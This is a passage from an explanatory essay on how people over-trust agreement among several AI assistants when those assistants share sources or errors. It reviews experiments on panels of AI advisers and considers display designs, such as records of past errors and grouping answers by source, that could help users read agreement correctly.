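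Most people corrected for the overlap either fully or hardly at all, and how much they corrected was related to their cognitive skills. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Neglect essentially disappeared when the researchers reduced the problem to two messages, but median neglect rose to 0.25 when they added more messages and kept the arithmetic just as easy. In another version, the vast majority gave the right answer when the same people worked with both the overlapping and the separate numbers. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that many people can correct for an overlap but don't notice it, or don't think through what it implies.

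The participants knew exactly how the computers produced the numbers and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. The voter doesn't know how her assistants produce their answers, so she couldn't subtract the overlap even if she thought of it. But she may distrust chatbots more than people distrust numbers in a laboratory. Given the experiment, she will probably count shared information more than once, but the 0.68 isn't an estimate of how much.

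People make a similar mistake with written reports. In 2019, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported that readers were about as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one original source as when each report had its own. They called this the illusion of consensus, and found it even in people who had just said that independent sources were more believable. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because readers who can't tell whether seemingly independent sources worked separately have grounds to discount them too.

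*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person whose information overlaps with an AI's but who treats the two as independent. The overlap makes the AI's advice less useful, and because the person counts the shared information twice, the advice can be worse than no advice.

For example, suppose the voter has her own rough estimate of how much the measure would raise, and then reads another in a newspaper column. If the two are equally reliable and err independently, her best guess is halfway between them, and its expected squared error is half that of either estimate alone. An assistant then repeats the column's figure, and she treats it as a third independent estimate. Averaging all three moves her guess two-thirds of the way to the column's figure and raises its expected squared error by 11% (from 1/2 to 5/9 of a single estimate's).

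### Panels of three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to a panel of AI advisers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person one of three tasks. Some judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a 1994 census profile. Others judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Every task had 50 cases with known answers.

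For each case, participants gave their own answer, read the advice one adviser at a time, and then gave a final answer. They also had to identify which features each adviser relied on, so they probably read the advice more carefully than most users of a side-by-side display would. Before seeing any advice, they were right 64% of the time on average.

In the main study, 260 people received advice from one, three or five advisers. On two of the tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

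Each adviser's advice was right in exactly 70% of cases. A participant in the dating task who always copied one adviser would therefore have beaten the typical participant who weighed that adviser's advice.

How much people relied on the panel depended much more on how it voted than on its size. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority of a five-member panel switched to the majority's answer.

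| Vote of the five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

On the reoffending and dating tasks, a single dissenting adviser made people significantly less willing to switch. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% could be due to chance.

Whether people were right to switch depends on whether the panel was right, and a unanimous panel persuaded them about as well when it was wrong. The results for three advisers show this most clearly:

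| Task and vote | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

The last column measures overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. On all three tasks, people were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the whole panel opposed it than when one adviser agreed with them. These averages come from few cases per person, because the panel was seldom unanimously wrong about a case the participant had got right.

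Following a unanimous panel was still a good policy in this experiment, because the five advisers were highly accurate when they all agreed. Tsuchiya and Baba acknowledge that what they call overreliance on consensus improved people's accuracy.

The paper interprets 3–2 votes as a source of confusion because seeing one did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task, while seeing a 4–1 vote improved it on all three. But a 3–2 vote also contains very little information. If the advisers erred independently, a 3–2 majority would count for no more than one adviser, which favours its answer by 2.3 to 1. A participant who disagrees with the majority and is right 64% of the time has evidence of 1.8 to 1 for the opposite answer. The majority would then be right about 57% of the time, so the participant would lose little by ignoring it. By the same calculation, a 4–1 majority would be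 right 88% of the time and a unanimous panel 97%. On this view, people who kept their own answer after a 3–2 vote behaved sensibly, but many of those who kept it after a 4–1 vote should have switched.

People's confidence rose after a unanimous vote and fell after a 2–1 vote. The average changes were small, about 0.4 to 0.5 points up and 0.2 points down on a scale from 0 to 6. In panels of five, confidence fell significantly after 3–2 votes on two of the three tasks. It didn't fall after 4–1 votes, so the effect of a single dissenter seems to depend on the size of the majority.

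### Pressure or arithmetic?

People might follow a majority because they treat it as evidence, or because opposing it is uncomfortable. Psychologists call these informational and normative conformity. Tsuchiya and Baba report that participants in Solomon Asch's study went along with a group's obviously wrong answer on 37% of trials on average.

They report signs of both kinds among their participants. One wrote that the majority "seemed more correct" after the advisers repeatedly disagreed with them. Another felt pressured by the repeated opinions, and a third simply counted votes.

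There is little evidence that participants felt pressured. When asked whether the AI seemed pushy, they gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Of 18 correlations testing whether people switched more often if they felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent than they were, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

In a second study, 88 new participants received advice from three AI advisers with human names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. Their accuracy and reliance on the advice didn't differ significantly from those of participants who saw the plain version. If people followed AI panels mainly because of social discomfort, making the advisers seem human would probably have had more effect.

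### Why these advisers differed more than chatbots do

Each adviser in the experiment was a decision tree, not a language model. A decision tree is a small program that reaches a verdict through a series of simple questions about the profile, such as whether the person is married. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on random portions of the same 500 cases, kept 30 to 36 that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, and drew each participant's panel from those. A language model, GPT-4o, then turned the three features that mattered most to each verdict into a short explanation.

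This procedure gave participants equally accurate advisers whose predictions varied. Real assistants differ in accuracy and often share mistakes, so the experiment's panels were probably more varied than the voter's. Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Five independent advisers with 70% accuracy are right 98.6% of the time when they all agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and follow the varying-difficulty pattern described earlier, they are right about 85% of the time when they all agree.

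If people switch to a unanimous panel's answer just as readily when its members share errors, they will accept more wrong answers than these participants did. The experiment didn't directly test whether people do this, because it didn't compare panels of varied members with panels of similar ones.

### Several answers from the same assistant

Researchers have also shown people several answers from one model. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, a question that only about 20% of people in a pilot study could answer. Participants then read one, two or three short passages that the researchers had edited from the output of a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany with equally plausible details about its universities. After reading, participants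 answered three comprehension questions.

People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI but scored higher on comprehension than people who read consistent ones. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. Reading three passages lowered comprehension overall. Since everyone answered the same question, the result may not apply to other topics.

Comparing two answers helps a reader catch an error only when the answers differ, which happens less often if the assistants' errors overlap. Suppose each assistant is right 80% of the time and the voter's first assistant is wrong. A second assistant with independent errors would contradict it 80% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.4, the second would contradict it only 48% of the time, and otherwise the voter would see the same wrong answer twice.

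Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer and ten answers to the same question, in either order. In one version of the display, colours marked similar passages. Participants' questionnaire answers about trust, workload and how human the model seemed did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with so few people.

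In interviews, several participants treated repetition as a sign of accuracy. One asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, got the same main answer every time, and said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another inferred from ten matching answers that the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Ten samples from one model are weak support for either conclusion, since a model can make the same mistake consistently.

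One of the study's own questions shows how a quick count of answers can mislead. In this riddle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and the reader must say who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers the paper prints as an example, eight named Keira first, though two of those went on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother. A reader who counted only the opening sentences would have chosen Keira, who can't have an elder brother.

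Disagreement affected people in less predictable ways. One participant who saw varied answers to the riddle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another asked who invented the light bulb and thought the range of answers showed how knowledgeable the model was. People who asked for career advice welcomed some variety. A user may therefore read different answers as errors or as breadth, depending partly on whether they expect the question to have one right answer.

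### Contradictions inside one answer

Readers can sometimes catch a mistake because an answer contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions along with answers, some of them wrong, that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity but attributed to a fictional assistant. Participants were more likely to accept an answer that came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right.

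Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but listed Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

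The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Even so, 19 participants mentioned contradictions as a reason for rejecting an answer, and several cited the Brazil example. The passages were short and required no outside knowledge, so the contradictions were easy to check, but most people still accepted the wrong answer.

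### When the parts of one system agree

Some AI systems combine several kinds of evidence, and a display can show the system's verdict from each kind alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing these partial verdicts affects people. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 judged each car three times, once from photographs, once from its specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial ones.

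The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether the partial verdicts agreed or not. Agreement therefore told participants nothing about whether to trust the advice. They treated it as reassuring anyway:

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agreed: accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Parts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
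| Parts disagreed: accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Parts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing people that the parts agreed made them follow both good and bad advice more often, while showing them that the parts disagreed had almost no effect. The researchers had instead predicted that visible disagreement would prompt people to scrutinise the advice.

The extra trust raised accuracy slightly, because the AI was better at the task than the participants. On cars where the parts agreed, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points. Over all the cars, it rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% across the experimental groups, and a participant who always followed the AI would have done better than most. If the participants had been more accurate than the AI, the extra trust would have made their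 decisions worse.

The experiment is weaker evidence of irrationality than it first appears. In ordinary use, agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's tests, for instance, unanimous answers were right far more often than divided ones. Nobody told the participants that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and they got no feedback from which to learn it. The results for wrong advice also come from only eight cars where the parts agreed and eight where they disagreed.

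The study shows that separate verdicts from a single model can persuade people much as separate opinions would. Mishra and colleagues point out that the photograph and specification verdicts could share the model's assumptions and errors. Someone who asks one assistant the same question in two ways and takes the matching answers as confirmation runs the same risk. The researchers suggest that people follow the apparent majority even when in doubt, but caution that their data can't establish this.

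### Why disagreement has such different effects

In most of the experiments, agreement tends to make people trust an answer more, whether or not it should. The results on disagreement conflict. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels. It lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their comprehension when they read Lee and colleagues' passages, and it had no visible effect on Mishra and colleagues' car buyers. In an earlier study by Lu and others, which Mishra and colleagues cite, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely less on the AI even when it was right.

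Differences in what people saw may explain some of this. The car buyers always saw a combined verdict, so they could treat the conflict between its parts as already settled. People who read one passage naming Germany and another naming the United Kingdom had to resolve the conflict themselves. Those who read panel votes one by one could see how much support their own answer had, but the explanations gave them little to check beyond the profile they were given.

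Disagreement probably helps most when it gives people something they can check. The figures in Theta's answer about Brazil were enough to disprove it, whereas a 3–2 vote shows only that at least two advisers are wrong. If the voter's assistants disagree and one quotes the clause that sets the tax rate, she can look it up. If they only answer yes or no, she may trust all of them less. None of the experiments compared these two situations directly, so this explanation is untested.

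The studies also measured different things. People can think less of an AI and still follow its advice, or understand a passage better without making a better decision. The studies by Tsuchiya and Baba and by Mishra and colleagues come closest to measuring what matters for the voter, because they recorded whether people accepted advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Good panels disagree often

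People who take disagreement as a sign of failure will distrust panels that are working well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often users would see a split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is

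1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. For five advisers who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a 26% chance of a split, although the majority would be right 94% of the time. With twenty advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet users would see a split on about 61% of questions.

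As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K, and the chance that the panel avoids a split shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or 80% accuracy. With less accurate advisers, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. At 70% accuracy, this happens once the panel reaches 14 advisers.

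Losing some confidence after a close vote can be right. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Sasahara and colleagues assume that as disagreement grows, people find advice harder to reconcile and perhaps rely on it less. They leave that assumption for experiments to test.

Shared errors usually make a panel agree more often than it would if its members erred independently. If the voter's five assistants were independent and 80% accurate, at least one would dissent on 67% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.4 and questions of varying difficulty, that falls to 39%. The correlated panel is unanimous almost twice as often, but its unanimous answers are less reliable.

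### The voter's question hasn't had its own experiment

People may treat agreement differently when the question is political. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study in which people discussed societal issues with several AI agents. The participants saw the agents as tools for calculating or searching and didn't take their agreement as a sign of reliability. Larger panels could also provoke resistance or polarise opinion. In their own study, Tsuchiya and Baba found that people did take agreement as a sign of correctness, and they attribute the difference to their tasks having right answers. In a debate with no right answer, people may care more about whether a view fits their values or their group's.

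A ballot measure raises both kinds of question. The voter might be persuaded if five assistants agreed on whether it would raise the tax, which is a factual question, just as the panels persuaded people judging incomes. But whether the tax should rise is a matter of opinion, and she might hold her own view more firmly if all five recommended voting against the measure. She may also have trouble separating the two questions, since a supporter of the measure could dismiss an accurate answer about its cost as opposition. Tsuchiya and Baba add that anyone who can run many copies of an AI could create an "artificial majority" to steer people.

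None of these experiments gave people answers from several real language models whose shared errors the researchers had measured, and none used political questions with known answers. A direct test would start with factual questions about past ballot measures and the answers that several commercial assistants gave. Researchers would first measure how often the assistants were wrong together. They would then show one group of participants a single assistant's answer and another group the whole panel's answers, and count how often each group accepted a wrong answer. A third group would see an equally accurate panel whose members rarely make the same mistake, to test whether people notice shared errors.

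## What could a comparison display show so that agreement is read correctly?

Some comparison displays show where the models agree and where they differ, and at least one company encourages users to trust the agreement. Perplexity's *What is Model Council*, which describes the company's comparison feature, advises users to "Move forward with confidence" when the models agree.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people understand how reliable the system is. A comparison display could do either, but researchers have tested few of the specific ideas for doing so on people using panels of language models.

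### A record of past mistakes

The most direct remedy is to show the voter how often her panel has been wrong when it agreed. Someone would have to collect factual questions about past ballot measures, establish the right answers, put the questions to all five assistants and count the mistakes for each kind of vote. With 400 yes/no questions, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Vote | Questions | Majority wrong |
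|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 250 | 20 (8%) |
| 4–1 | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 3–2 | 60 | 26 (43%) |

The display could print "wrong 20 times out of 250 on past questions like this" beside five matching answers. The count is more useful than "8%" alone because it shows how little data there is. With so few questions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%.

The voter has seen five yeses, though, and the panel may be wrong more often when it agrees on yes than when it agrees on no. Suppose it was unanimous for yes on 100 questions and wrong on 14 of them, and unanimous for no on 150 and wrong on 6. The error rate she needs is then 14%, but it rests on only 100 questions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 22%. Narrower categories fit her question better, but they contain fewer questions, which makes the estimate less certain.

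The 14% also depends on how many of the old measures raised a tax. When all five assistants said yes, they were right 86 times and wrong 14 times. If tax rises were half as common on the new ballot, relative to measures that leave taxes alone, there would be only 43 right yeses for every 14 wrong ones. A unanimous yes would then be wrong 25% of the time, even though the assistants were no worse than before.

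The record may also overstate the panel's accuracy. People have written about old measures for years, and the assistants may be recalling text from their training data, as the models may have done in Douven's forecasting tests. Using only measures newer than the training data would help, but a web search today would still find articles written after those votes, which the voter's assistants won't have for her election. Companies also change their assistants, and each change would mean asking all 2,000 questions again.

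Some evidence suggests that people can use this kind of information. Mishra and colleagues cite studies in which people became better at telling good advice from bad when they learned how likely an AI was to be right, where it tended to fail or how uncertain it was. Those studies weren't about panels, and apparently no one has tested a display of a panel's record with users. As Microsoft describes it, Model Council's summary doesn't include an error rate.

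### Where the answers come from

A display could also show what the assistants have in common, such as a developer, a base model or a cited page. Suppose all five answer yes. Two cite a local newspaper article, one cites a television station's rewrite of it, one cites an online encyclopedia entry whose only footnote leads to it, and one retrieved it without citing anything. The voter sees five company names and three different links, but all five answers depend on one reporter's reading of the measure.

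If the reporter is right about such questions 80% of the time, and each assistant independently reports the article correctly 95% of the time, then each assistant is right 77% of the time. If five assistants were each right that often and erred independently, their agreement would move the voter from even odds to about 420 to 1. But these five all relied on the same article, so their agreement shows only that the article says yes, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Comparing the answers guarded against one assistant misreading the article, and so raised her confidence from 77% to 80%. If the assistants had instead relied on three separate sources, each right 80% of the time and erring independently, the odds would be about 64 to 1.

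Listing the sources may not be enough. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants double-counted the overlapping numbers even though they knew how the computers produced them. People did much better with only two messages, which suggests that the display should group the assistants by source and show the voter "one article, five assistants". Nobody seems to have tested such a label on users of a model panel. Mishra and colleagues propose experiments that vary how independent the sources are.

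Grouping sources by web address would miss the connection between the station and the encyclopedia. Software could look for copied passages, but it would miss text that a reporter had completely rephrased. An assistant can also link to a page that had little to do with its answer. Labels for developers and base models are easy to add where that information is public, but they can mislead where it isn't. The Google and Writer models that made nearly identical mistakes would have appeared under two different names.

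A warning about a shared source can also make a voter doubt a correct answer. If all five assistants had read the text of the measure and reported it correctly, the label "one source" would be accurate, but the voter would have no reason to doubt them. The label therefore has to identify the source.

Users of Microsoft's Model Council can do part of this by hand, by comparing whatever links its two reports contain.

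### Models that make different mistakes

A designer could choose assistants that share fewer errors instead of warning the voter about shared ones. The marked questions used for the panel's record could also be used to make this choice. Suppose the designer must choose a partner for assistant A, which missed 80 of the 400 questions. B missed 64, and A also missed 60 of those. C missed 88, but A missed only 28 of those.

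| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Questions where it agrees with A | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 84% | 376 | 60 (16%) |
| C | 78% | 288 | 28 (10%) |

C is the weaker model, but its agreement with A is better evidence that an answer is right. Comparing A with C also leaves the voter with more unresolved questions, since they disagree on 112 of the 400, while A and B disagree on only 24.

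Readers could not have inferred this difference from the companies' names. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between the hidden scores of models from the same developer and 0.4 to 0.5 between those of models from different developers. The gap was smaller on general knowledge, with about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across developers. Different company names are therefore some evidence that two models are less alike, but the strength of that evidence depends on the subject, and there are exceptions. Microsoft's Model Council combines a GPT model with a Claude model, and in Kohli's nine-model test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second most similar errors of any pair, though newer versions may differ.

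Choosing models only for their differences would also fail, because a model that guesses at random shares few errors with any other. A designer who compares many candidates on only 400 questions may pick a pair that looked different by luck, and should check the choice on fresh questions. When Turkmen and colleagues chose models for the information they added, accuracy improved only slightly. Researchers haven't tested whether users read agreement more accurately when a panel's models are dissimilar than when they are similar.

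### A dissent and its reason

If four assistants answer yes and one answers no, a summary that reports "most models agree" hides the dissenting answer, which is the most useful thing on the screen. Tsuchiya and Baba found that a lone dissent can make people less willing to give up their own answer. Including a reason for the dissent could do more, because the voter could check it.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested a version of this by asking 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw a model's prediction for each review, and eight of the predictions were wrong. One group saw only the predictions. A second also saw the words in each review that supported the prediction, highlighted. A third saw all of this plus the opposite prediction from a second model, with its own highlighted words. A fourth saw the first model's evidence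 for and against its own prediction.

People who saw the second model's dissent followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw one explanation. They also did so less often than people who saw a single model's evidence for both sides, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the effect.

But accuracy didn't change significantly in any group, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. Participants probably rejected more of the first model's right predictions as well as more of its wrong ones. Rejecting just one more of the eight wrong predictions would otherwise have raised a person's score by five points. Their agreement with the first model, on a scale that corrects for chance, was 0.34 with one explanation. With the dissent, it fell to about the level of people who had no AI help (0.12), so the dissent seems to have mostly cancelled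 the advice's influence. That did no harm here, because the first model was right on only 60% of these reviews and people without help were right on 61%. If the first model had been much better than the participants, cancelling its influence would have made them less accurate.

Mishra and colleagues cite this experiment for a different finding, that adding each model's reasons to a simple signal of disagreement could increase overreliance, but the experiment doesn't support that. Overreliance fell, and everyone who learned that the second model disagreed also saw its reasons, so there was no group that saw only the signal to compare them with.

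In Mishra and colleagues' study, adding a written reason to each verdict raised the rate at which car buyers who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice from 72% to 77%. The rate for wrong advice barely changed, from 64% to 65%. These figures combine cars where the verdicts agreed with cars where they didn't. Each reason supported only its own verdict, and the researchers did not let the combined explanation mention any conflict, so when the photographs and the specifications led to different verdicts, buyers never learned why.

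The worry is still reasonable, because explanations can make people accept wrong answers. Some of Reingold and colleagues' participants reported following whichever model had highlighted more words, and a long, fluent dissent might persuade the voter in the same way. A dissent is usually wrong. In the invented record above, the lone dissenter was right on 22 of 90 questions. Giving both sides equal space would make them look equally likely to be right, so the display should print that count beside the dissent.

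Mishra and colleagues suggest that a display might show the models' separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explain both the conflict and what it means for reliability. These suggestions are untested. The first might not work for long, because users would learn that the models agree when they don't see separate verdicts.

Some products, including Model Council, already point out disagreement, and Perplexity tells its users that it shows them when "to dig deeper".

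### The user's answer before the models'

A display could ask the voter for her own answer before showing the assistants' answers. Her answer would then be independent of theirs, but she might combine them badly. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people like to choose among opinions but rarely do better than a simple average of them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a fixed rule in *Beyond AI advice*, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

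They call this a hybrid confirmation tree. It gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but it needs the second person only when the first two votes differ. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and they err independently, the tree is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If people are right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time. It beats that AI alone only if the people are right more than two-thirds of the time.

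Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets); finding lesions in colonoscopies (two); judging the tone of beer and book reviews; spotting fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos and false headlines; and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI help, applied the rule to each pair, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

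The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. What happened when the person and the AI disagreed explains most of this:

| | Person decides after seeing AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer right | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice tended to keep their first answer whether or not the AI was right. So asking the voter to commit to an answer first could make her stubborn unless something else settles the disagreement. The tie-breakers did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they sided with it more than half the time, which suggests that cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. The tree was about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong.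 Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree did better overall.

These results come from recombining old answers, and nobody in the study used the tree. The tree also needs another person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When that tie-breaker was among the weakest performers, people did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all involving the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

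To use the tree, the voter would read the measure, write down yes or no, and only then look at the panel's answer. If the two answers differed, she would ask a neighbour who had read the measure and hadn't heard either answer. If a campaign had misled both the neighbour and the assistants, the neighbour's answer would confirm the error. The study used one AI per task, so how well the tree works with a panel is unknown. In Model Council, as Microsoft describes it, the user compares finished reports, so her own first answer isn't part of the comparison.

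### The text of the measure

Finally, the display could give the voter a source the models didn't write. A link next to the five answers could open the official text at the clause that sets the tax rate.

Research on explanations gives some reason to expect this to work. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that explanations help most when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer. In an experiment they also cite, people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they focused on the model instead of the case. A link to the clause draws attention to the case. But these studies were of single systems, so researchers would still have to test the link with people comparing several assistants.

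A person's own reading of the text can outweigh the whole panel. In the newspaper article example, the five yeses favored yes by 4 to 1. If the voter, who is right about such clauses 90% of the time, reads the clause herself and concludes that the tax would not rise, her reading favors no by 9 to 1. The combined evidence leaves a 31% chance that the answer is yes. If she had taken the five yeses as 420 to 1, she would have dismissed her own reading as a mistake.

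The text may be long or confusing, and a clause that raises the rate can be a page away from one that exempts most buyers. She can learn from it whether the tax rises, but she would need a budget analysis to learn how much money the rise would bring in. The link also has to lead to a source other than those the assistants used, since a campaign's summary of the measure would only repeat what misled them.

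Among current products, Critique, the reviewing feature in Microsoft's Copilot, comes closest to such a display. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the second model favours reputable sources and ties key statements to clear citations, which makes a report easier to trace. The user still has to open the citations to check the statements.

She won't open them every time, so the display also has to help her decide when to check. Perplexity advises digging deeper where models disagree, which is a sensible use of limited time. In the invented record, checking the 150 split votes would uncover 48 wrong majorities, about one in three. Checking the 250 unanimous answers would uncover 20 errors, about one in 12. But a voter who checks only when her assistants disagree would miss those 20, which are 29% of the panel's mistakes.
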